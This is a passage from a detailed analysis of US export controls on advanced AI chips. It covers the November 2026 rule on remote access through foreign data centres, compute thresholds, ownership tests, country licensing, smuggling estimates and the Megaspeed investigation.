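Companies built data centres to meet that demand. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but renting gave Chinese companies much the same computing power with little legal risk.

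### The unfinished proposal to check cloud customers

The Commerce Department had already proposed a different approach in January 2024, which was to require American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers and storage) to run customer identification programmes. A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, verify the customer's identity, and make its foreign resellers do the same.

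The idea went back to a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise their attacks, and a 2023 order extended it to AI. Providers would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce had not yet decided which technical conditions would make a model large enough to trigger this requirement, according to Access Partnership's *US DoC issues proposed rulemaking on cybersecurity and AI for IaaS providers*.

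The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the Commerce Department has not issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the AI reports in January 2025.

In one respect the proposal was much broader than an AI rule needed to be, because it covered foreigners who rented an ordinary web server as well as those who rented thousands of chips. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) points out that most of the group's members are small and medium-sized businesses. They would have had to check foreign customers who had nothing to do with AI. But the proposal would not have covered an Indonesian company with its own data centre, and it would have required identity checks but no licences.

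California nearly adopted a narrower version. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. SB 53, which replaced it, does not include this requirement.

### 2,300 chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one rental. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a total of 2,304. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta for a customer it had already found, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech.

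No step clearly needed a licence at the time. Aivres shipped the servers to an Indonesian company, and BIS had stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule that would have required a licence for Indonesia. INF Tech received only the use of the chips, which was not an export under the 2009 reasoning. If INF Tech had bought the same servers for an office in Jakarta, the 2023 control on overseas subsidiaries would have applied.

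### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) targets deals like that one. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" throughout, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

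Suppose a Norwegian company wants to buy 2,000 H100s from an American manufacturer and rent half of them to the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. The American manufacturer has to consider the following points.

Section 744.24 covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, some related products under other entries, and the software and technology that go with them. A foreign-made server that contains covered American chips is also covered, however small their share of its value, because Morrison Foerster explains that the usual allowance for minor US content does not apply. No licence exception is available either. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

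The control applies to data centres in every foreign country, including allies such as Norway. A customer meets the test if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries. The German subsidiary meets this test because its parent is Chinese.

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' processing-performance scores. An H100 scores 15,832, so 1,000 of them total about 15.8 million, and the manufacturer needs a licence. With 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million, and the manufacturer would not need one.

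Law firms describe the calculation differently when a data centre has several Chinese-owned tenants. Katten refers to computing power provided to a single restricted company, whereas WilmerHale counts the access that all such companies receive at a site. Ten tenants with 100 H100s each would take the site over the limit on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's, so a cautious operator will add the tenants' computing power together.

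An operator also has to add up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the only link is digital. An operator with 500 H100s for the carmaker in Oslo and 500 in Bergen therefore has to count all 1,000 together if the sites work as one. This resembles a bank's duty to add together one person's cash deposits on the same day, and it is similarly limited, since nobody has to add up what the carmaker rents from unrelated companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which could be sensible record-keeping or a way to stay below the threshold.

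The manufacturer needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but BIS has made it hard to claim ignorance. The manufacturer must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership. If the Norwegian company cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a restricted use unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before shipping.

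The questions cover more than the licence requirement does. An ownership check would pick up a Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder, even though the company's headquarters and ultimate parent may both be outside the listed countries. BIS says in the rule's preamble that it wants to catch restructurings and spin-offs meant to avoid the control, so a seller who finds such a shareholder will probably ask more questions before deciding that no licence is needed.

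If a licence is needed, BIS will decide case by case, with no stated presumption that it will refuse. It has not explained in any detail what would persuade it to grant one.

### When a data centre changes tenants

A change of tenant can create the need for a licence. If the Norwegian company first rents its chips to a Danish bank and later rents 1,000 of them to the carmaker, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, although the chips have not moved. The owner or operator of the data centre then needs the licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

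To make sure that owners know this, BIS requires a warning at the time of sale. According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that use above the limit for restricted companies will need one, and that whoever makes the change has to apply. National Law Review adds that the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow the know-your-customer guidance. The notices will be useful in an investigation, because an operator who received one can hardly claim it didn't know about the rule.

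Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop. Under the rule, those that do neither "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. If the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed, it is hard to say what the operator has exported or transferred. That may be why BIS threatens to restrict future chip exports instead of threatening penalties. The threat is still serious for a company that depends on buying each new generation of Nvidia chips.

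The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned governments that their countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export-control system if they tolerate evasion.

### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video in an app or the products shown on a shopping site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exporter must still report the arrangement to BIS.

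The exception is valuable to Chinese-owned social media and shopping companies, which serve hundreds of millions of people outside China and want chips near those users. It is also hard to police, because a chip used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model, and the exporter, who has to make the report, is usually in another country. BIS tries to address this by requiring that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, but checking this would require someone to monitor what the chips were doing.

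The boundary may also be hard to apply to newer recommenders. WilmerHale writes that the definition excludes systems that generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a broader exclusion, covering systems that incorporate generative models. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou introduced OneRec, which uses a generative model to choose among existing videos. OneRec creates no new content, so it could qualify under WilmerHale's description but fail under Legal 500's.

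### Customers who work for somebody else

A Chinese company cannot avoid the limit just by paying a foreign firm to train a model. If a Singaporean contractor rents the computing power, for example, the rental can count as its Chinese client's own. According to Katten, this also applies if the contractor provides the client with only a model.

This works reasonably well for a contract to train one model. The contractor knows who its client is, the client gets the result, and the whole cluster works for that client. The data centre may not know about the client, but it can ask the contractor, and the chip supplier can ask the data centre.

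Providing a model is much less clearly defined. A French company might rent 2,000 H100s in Sweden, run a model on them and sell access through an API to thousands of business customers, 30 of them Chinese-owned and together responsible for 2 per cent of the traffic. If BIS counts all the chips behind the service, the company is well over the limit, but if it counts only the share used by the Chinese-owned customers, the total is equivalent to 40 chips. The share is the more sensible measure, since the rule is about significant volumes of computing power, but an operator that has to satisfy a nervous supplier may refuse Chinese-owned customers altogether.

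A published BIS rule may now affect Chinese customers' access to a model running in Sweden. That would be strange, because the same customers can use a model running in Virginia without a licence unless BIS sends the developer another letter.

The check is also weaker when computing power passes through several companies. A data centre may rent to a cloud company, which sells capacity to a reseller, which serves an AI contractor with a Chinese client. The chip seller has to get evidence about the data centre's customers, but the reseller and the contractor have their own reasons to keep client lists private. BIS's presumption gives the chip seller a reason to insist on that evidence, but no way to detect a false answer.

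### What 12 million TPP buys

The limit of 12 million equals the combined score of about 758 H100 chips. National Law Review estimates that it takes five of the newer Blackwell racks that Indosat bought, counted together, to exceed it.

For 16-bit arithmetic, dividing the TPP by 16 gives the speed in trillions of operations per second. Twelve million TPP is therefore 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at full speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷ at the 40 per cent that a large training run might achieve. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

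Over 90 days: (3 × 10¹⁷) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To reach 10²⁵ FLOP: 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ÷ 86,400 ≈ 386 days

The INF Tech cluster is almost seven times as large. The comparison below uses National Law Review's figure of about 2.6 million TPP per rack and assumes the same 40 per cent efficiency.

| | At the limit | INF Tech cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 758 H100s | 2,304 Blackwell chips |
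| Aggregate TPP | 12 million | 83 million |
| Training compute in 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 56 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 1.5 years |

A Chinese company that stays under the limit at one site could not train a model on the scale that the American state laws cover, but it could still train a capable one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models of late 2024, on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would take about five months to do the same training. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so the whole project used more. But if the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months or so, in two years the same number of rented chips will do what takes eight times as many today.

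BIS was also concerned about running models, and the limit allows more of this than it appears to. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported serving its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 1,800 H800s. A rental just under the limit could support a service about two-fifths that size, and would cost about $13 million a year at $2 an hour for each chip.

A limit on capacity also doesn't account for how long a tenant keeps the chips. A tenant who takes 2,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit after using fewer than 100,000 chip-hours, whereas one who keeps 700 for a year stays under it and uses more than 6 million. Chip-hours would be a better measure of how much training a tenant can do. But the seller of the chips has to judge before the rental starts, when it is easier to find out how many chips a tenant will get than how long the tenant will keep them.

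The 12 million TPP limit is low compared with earlier American limits. The January 2025 rule would have let a customer receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, although that limit applied to shipments, not use. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. But 758 H100s draw only about 1 megawatt, including their cooling and supporting equipment, so a supplier that used the older advice to decide whom to question would miss many sites that can now need a licence.

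### Did an older rule already cover it?

In the preamble to the November rule, BIS also maintains that the 2023 control on chips for Chinese-owned companies already applied if such a company was a data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the "total compute", according to WilmerHale. BIS says that suppliers that broke this rule should disclose it voluntarily. A data-centre company that thought it was complying in 2024 might now have to decide whether to report itself.

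BIS can reasonably argue that the 2023 control covers deals like INF Tech's. The control applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries. If a landlord buys a specific set of servers because a Chinese company has agreed to use all of them, it is natural to say the servers are for that company. Otherwise anyone could avoid the control by putting a local firm's name on the invoice.

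The text did not mention rental, however, and it set no 50 per cent line. BIS had said in its guidance that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations. In October 2023, in the same document that created the control, BIS asked the public how it might deal with Chinese companies' use of cloud services, which suggests it did not believe that it had just dealt with the largest cases. National Law Review treats the claim as retroactive and is openly sarcastic about it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable".

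Courts generally do not let an agency punish a company for violating a rule if the company had no fair chance of knowing how the agency interpreted it. This principle would help a supplier that relied on the old guidance in good faith. It would help less with deals made after BIS published its interpretation, and not much if internal emails showed that the supplier understood that the local buyer was a front.

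Nvidia seems to have applied a similar threshold shortly before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in early November the company told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could meet that requirement and still break the new rule. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Chinese customers could rent 4,900, more than six times the new limit.

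The two controls therefore cover different rentals, as the examples below show. The last column uses BIS's reading of the 2023 control. It also assumes that the 2023 control has no minimum size, because BIS has applied the 12 million figure only to the new control.

| What a Chinese-owned company rents | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50% of the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 10,000 H100s in Norway | No | No |
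| 2,000 of 10,000 H100s in Norway | Yes | No |
| 300 of 400 H100s in Norway | No | Yes |
| All 2,304 chips in a data centre like INF Tech's | Yes | Yes |

In the third case the rental is below 5 million TPP, but the chips would still need a licence. The percentage also depends on what counts as the site. If INF Tech's racks share a data centre with a larger set of servers for Indosat's other customers, INF Tech might use all of its own cluster but less than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS would then have to explain whether "total compute" covers the cluster, the data centre or the company's whole network.

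### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS has the strongest case for requiring a licence when chips are about to be shipped to a data centre abroad. It has long required licences based on how a buyer will use an item, and a manufacturer that ships chips for a Chinese tenant's use is still exporting goods. This is consistent with the 2009 opinion, which addressed the company that provides the service, not the company that supplies its hardware.

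Changes of tenant are harder to fit into export law. A change of end use can count as an in-country transfer, for example when a factory switches a machine tool from making tractor parts to making missile parts. BIS argues that the end use of a data centre's chips also changes when the data centre begins to serve a restricted company. But the operator keeps the chips, runs the same kind of work on them and may change tenants every hour. WilmerHale says BIS appears to be expanding its authority, because it would be regulating a service that foreigners provide outside the United States.

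Congress has considered giving BIS that authority explicitly. The House passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed the current version in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes that vote partly to the controls on advanced chips, which had drawn attention to what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers. The Senate has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale confirmed on 18 November that it was not law. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

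Opponents of the rule will ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power. BIS can answer that the bill goes further than the November rule because it covers remote use of anything subject to the EAR. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, which the rule does not cover. The bill's history is therefore a good argument against the broadest reading of BIS's powers, but a weaker one against a licence requirement for hardware going abroad.

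A court may never decide the question. The 2018 export-control statute limits judicial review, and a foreign data-centre operator might hesitate to sue the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips. A company accused of breaking the 50 per cent rule in 2024 would have more reason to go to court.

The rule also had difficulty getting through the government. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule might help the Commerce Department answer its critics. When BIS published the rule, it said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

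Most of the early public reaction has come from law firms, whose clients have to comply. Morrison Foerster says industry should comment in particular on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites. Katten sees some good news for data centres in allied countries, where the rule does not ban American chips, but warns that lenders and investors also need to look at a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight says enforcement inquiries are possible, given growing concern in both parties about remote access. How many Chinese companies lose their rented chips will depend on how many licences BIS grants after the February deadline.

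### Rentals that nobody has to check

Small rentals don't need a licence if they stay under 12 million TPP and, on BIS's reading, under half of the site. A Chinese group could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators, 2,800 chips in all, without exceeding the limit at any of them. Training one large model across the four would be slow and awkward, and connecting them might make them count as linked data centres. But the group could run copies of a finished model without connecting the sites. Each operator would see only a modest rental, and no one would have to report the total.

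Section 744.24 does not limit how much computing power customers from other countries can rent. If an Indian, Brazilian or Saudi company rents 20,000 H100s in Norway for its own work, the section does not apply, whatever model the company means to train. The Norwegian provider will probably learn who owns the customer, since its chip supplier now needs that information, but the section does not require it to ask whether the customer can be trusted with so much computing power. Treasury sanctions and the controls on weapons work still apply, but they depend on someone recognising a sanctioned name or a forbidden purpose. A careful criminal group renting through a foreign company with a clean record would reveal neither.

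The largest omission is computing power rented inside the United States. The November rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia, even if it could not rent 1,000 in Oslo without a licence for the chips. American cloud companies may refuse such a customer for their own reasons, and BIS has warned them about training models for military or weapons use. The 2024 proposal would require them to identify their foreign customers and report the largest training runs, but it has not been finalised.

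## How do AI chips change hands outside the licensing system?

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone runs a model on it, and its owner can resell it years later. Unlike gun law, US export law has no exemption for small or occasional sellers. A company in Kuala Lumpur that sells one used H100 to a local firm may need a licence, just as Nvidia would, but BIS can learn far less about that sale than about Nvidia's.

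### From the factory to the second owner

Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them, so the first check happens at the factory. In late 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made component inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Huawei had apparently obtained it through another Chinese firm's order. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued a few months later by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips. A Federal Register notice of April 2026 summarises three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer that meets the criteria for being "authorised".

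The November 2026 rule narrowed those routes. Only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries can now count as authorised. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Once AI chips leave the factory, each seller has to check the next buyer. Suppose Nvidia sells eight H200s to a server builder in California, and the finished server eventually reaches Malaysia. Suppose also that none of the buyers has a Chinese parent company or appears on a government list.

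| Sale | Who checks the buyer | Licence needed? | Record outside the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to the server builder | Nvidia | No, the goods stay in the country | None |
| Server builder to a distributor in Germany | Server builder | No | US export declaration |
| Distributor to a research company in Poland | Distributor | No | None in the United States |
| Research company to a local dealer in used equipment | Research company | No | None |
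| Dealer to a company in Malaysia | Dealer | Yes | Only if the dealer applies |

The Polish dealer in the last sale has the same duty as an American exporter. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) uses the phrase "follows the items" for the new control on remote access, and this is also true of chip controls generally. An H100 stays on the control list as it ages because its TPP does not change. A bank that repossesses a failed data centre's servers and auctions them also takes on these duties, even if it has never exported anything.

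Chips become harder to track after export because most official records are made when goods leave the United States. BIS generally requires companies to keep records for five years, but they do not have to send BIS a copy each time a chip changes hands abroad. No government keeps a register of chip owners like those for car owners. Nvidia can record serial numbers when it ships chips, but it may not see a chip again unless someone asks for a repair.

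Even that opportunity is unreliable. Nvidia has said that it does not support diverted products, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen, China, were repairing Nvidia's banned chips. These repair businesses are good evidence that a substantial number of the chips were in use in China, though some of the older ones had probably arrived before the controls.

A resale inside the United States comes closest to a private gun sale, because the seller needs no licence and no third party has to run a check. The seller commits an offence if it knows that the buyer plans an illegal export, but without a red flag it has little reason to ask.

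### Licences by country

The five-country licence requirement applies to sales within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well as sales to them. BIS reviews applications case by case and, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. BIS may therefore refuse a licence for a sale to an honest Indonesian buyer because of the Indonesian government's record.

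This puts the five countries in a worse position than some that have needed licences for longer. Applications for Saudi Arabia, for example, start from a presumption of approval.

| Destination of top-end AI chips | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, for H200-class chips or weaker, shipped from the US | Yes | Case by case, on conditions |
| China and Macau, for anything stronger; other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |
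| The five countries | Yes, unless the recipient is US-headquartered and the seller files monthly reports | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the recipient and all users are approved | Presumption of approval |
| Others in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Most allies, such as Norway and Japan | Not because of the destination | Does not arise |

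A buyer with a Chinese parent faces a presumption of denial in any of these places outside China and Macau.

The five-country requirement has no allowance for small orders, so a university in Jakarta that wants a single server of eight H200s needs a licence. The January 2025 rule had one, called License Exception Low Processing Performance. Its limit for each recipient was 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, or $51 million of hardware at $30,000 a chip. Ten companies that appeared to be unrelated could have bought 17,000 chips a year between them, and no single seller would necessarily have seen the total. BIS never enforced the rule and removed the exception in November 2026, so there is no record of how buyers would have used it.

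Without a volume threshold, buyers gain nothing by splitting an order, but BIS has to process applications for even trivial orders. Some sellers will probably turn small customers away instead of applying for a license, and those customers may then look for second-hand chips.

The exclusion for US-headquartered recipients exists because BIS considers them less likely to pass chips on. It covers an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, for instance, though the separate control on remote access (section 744.24) still applies to Chinese tenants. If the company later sells its old servers to a Malaysian firm, the sale needs a licence because the new user is not American. BIS can see from the monthly reports where the servers first went, but it would learn of the later sale only if somebody reported it or applied for a licence.

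### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight list the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the new requirements in the November rule, but A&O Shearman treat it as a continuation of a rule from July 2026.

The July rule explains most of the difference. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, BIS moved the UAE out of group D:4 and into a group of close partners, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. But BIS said it would keep enforcing the requirement except for approved recipients. For top-end chips, it said this in the rule's preamble and did not amend the regulation itself. The worldwide requirement of January 2025, though unenforced, was still in the regulations and formally covered the UAE. When BIS deleted the worldwide requirement in November, it needed to name the UAE separately.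 The UAE requirement is therefore probably new in the text of the regulations but not in practice.

The approved recipients are UAE government agencies, eight American companies (including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) and two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and its cloud business Core42. State-owned companies do not count as government agencies. G42 and Core42 are approved for only 270 days, until about 10 April 2027, unless they become "U.S. companies" or successfully apply to stay on the list.

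The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but purchasers and intermediaries need not be, according to Mondaq. A distributor that BIS has never examined may therefore handle the chips on the way. End-use controls also still apply, so Core42 could not rely on the approval to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

### H200s for China

The United States also lets some advanced chips into China legally. The case-by-case policy of January 2026 covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the policy would add about 100 license applications a year.

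The seller must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume shipped for American use, measured in TPP from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application. For example, if Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap therefore rises with American sales, regardless of how many chips China already has.

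An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims. This is a sound way to check the chips' power, but it cannot show who will use them. BIS relies on information from the Chinese buyer for that. The buyer must describe its customer checks and physical security, and the application must name any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military use.

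If the buyer rents the chips out, one condition requires the seller to verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. BIS wrote this condition while it was declining to enforce its own control on weights. Taken literally, the condition would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, because the application could not name every future downloader. BIS was probably thinking of private transfers, but the text makes no exception for publication.

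The policy covers only chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its Singapore office still faces a presumption of denial. This gives Chinese companies a reason to build at home rather than abroad, because they have a better chance of getting the chips there. That incentive is hard to reconcile with an effort to limit China's domestic computing power. However, the policy's narrow scope makes it easier for BIS to count the chips against the 50 per cent cap.

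### Who owns the buyer?

BIS applies several ownership tests, and a buyer can pass one and fail another. The headquarters test in the chip controls covers a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries even if the group is not on a government list.

Sellers apparently did not always apply that test after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the "opening" for such sales to that announcement. BIS says its 2023 control on Chinese subsidiaries never lapsed.

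The second test concerns the Entity List. Before September 2025, a listing generally covered only the named company, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying. BIS then extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own by 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. BIS adds their stakes together, so if three listed companies hold 20, 20 and 15 per cent of a business in Dubai, their combined 55 per cent means the business needs the same licences as its owners.

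BIS suspended this 50 per cent rule as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. The rule matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese parent's subsidiaries. It would matter for the business in Dubai if no single parent controlled it.

Both tests can miss a company whose real controller is not its legal owner. The November rule's customer checks partly address this because they cover control as well as ownership. Holland & Knight read that as an expansive view of who counts as a parent. But control without shares may rest on a private agreement or a loan, and a seller is unlikely to see either.

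### How many chips are smuggled?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is of limited use for judging whether the controls work, because it runs from a minor problem to enough chips to supply several of the largest AI companies.

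The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $40,000 to $60,000, that would be about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 67,000 to 100,000 a year at that rate. This is somewhat below the middle estimate for 2024 but of the same order of magnitude. But both figures rely on sellers' advertisements, documents and interviews, and dealers in banned goods may exaggerate what they can supply.

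Court cases are better evidence about particular shipments:

- In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. They had falsified shipping papers.
- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through third countries. One of the companies involved was registered as an estate agency.
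- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker that was not itself a defendant. The charges concern servers that allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The prosecutors also allege that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas.

Only the Texas case had produced guilty pleas when the Justice Department announced it, and the descriptions of the other two cases are based on charges. At $40,000 a chip, the Texas shipments come to about 4,000 chips, a small fraction of even a cautious estimate of the number smuggled in one year. Either most smuggling goes unpunished or the estimates are too high, and these cases are not enough to determine which is true.

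In both the Texas and Florida cases, the buyers got their chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no licence. Stricter licensing for Malaysia would not have affected those first purchases, but it gives customs officers a reason to stop a shipment that lacks a licence.

Foreign governments can prosecute too, but usually under their own laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Singapore has no general duty to enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors had to show that somebody had deceived the seller. Deception is easier to prove if the seller asked who the end user was and kept a record of the answer.

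### Megaspeed

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game company. According to ownership records described in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), all its shares passed in March 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed. By November 2023 the shares belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong.

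Megaspeed's assets rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue went from nothing to more than $294 million, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years (Silberling, 2026, *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*). Purchases on that scale by a new company would be a red flag under ordinary export guidance, though many data-centre start-ups have borrowed heavily to buy chips.

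The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of the investigation, most of Megaspeed's chips came from the American arm of a Chinese company that the United States had penalised for supplying the military. Megaspeed put them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently to serve customers in China remotely.

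A BIS official visited one of the Malaysian sites in September 2024. An Arabic summary of the same reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, says the Americans were troubled to find Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, because somebody could ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. There can be an innocent reason for boxed equipment, since a new data centre often receives servers before it has the power and cooling to run them.

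Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports. Singapore had opened an investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its authorities suspected Alice Huang of giving inaccurate information to play down her role, but concluded that they had insufficient evidence of a crime. The US Justice Department has reportedly taken over the American investigation.

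In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid reports of a relationship with her. The two are not related. Some American officials reportedly believe that she worked for Beijing. China denies this, and the attorney general said that his department had reached no conclusion. This doesn't show where Megaspeed's chips went, but it makes Nvidia's assurances about this customer less persuasive without independent confirmation.

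The American case does not have to depend on smuggling. Under BIS's disputed reading, its 2023 control also covers chips that a Chinese company purchased "directly or indirectly". If Megaspeed bought chips on behalf of Chinese customers, it could be in legal trouble even if every chip is still in Malaysia. Megaspeed has hired a law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A count could largely settle whether any are missing, but it would not show who paid for them or who has been using them.

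### Checks by Nvidia and BIS

Unlike BIS, Nvidia can refuse a customer without proving anything, and a data-centre company that wants the next generation of chips has a strong reason to cooperate with Nvidia.

Nvidia's reported demand that 51 per cent of an operator's business be non-Chinese is a fairly weak safeguard against diversion. It concerns whom an operator rents to, so an operator with no Chinese tenants could meet it and still resell its servers. It is also unclear whether "business" means revenue, customers or computing power. And Nvidia earns money from every sale it approves, so it has less reason than a regulator to doubt a plausible answer. It does have some reason to be careful, because it could face penalties and a scandal could lead BIS to tighten the rules for everyone.

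BIS has the opposite problem, with strong powers but few inspectors. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, across all controlled products. Grunewald and Fist noted that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau has since put more effort into enforcement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). But the November rule gives it five more countries' licence applications to investigate.

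An inspector does not have to look at every chip. Suppose a company has bought 50,000 and has secretly sold 5 per cent of them. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales records, and asks to see those chips, has this chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

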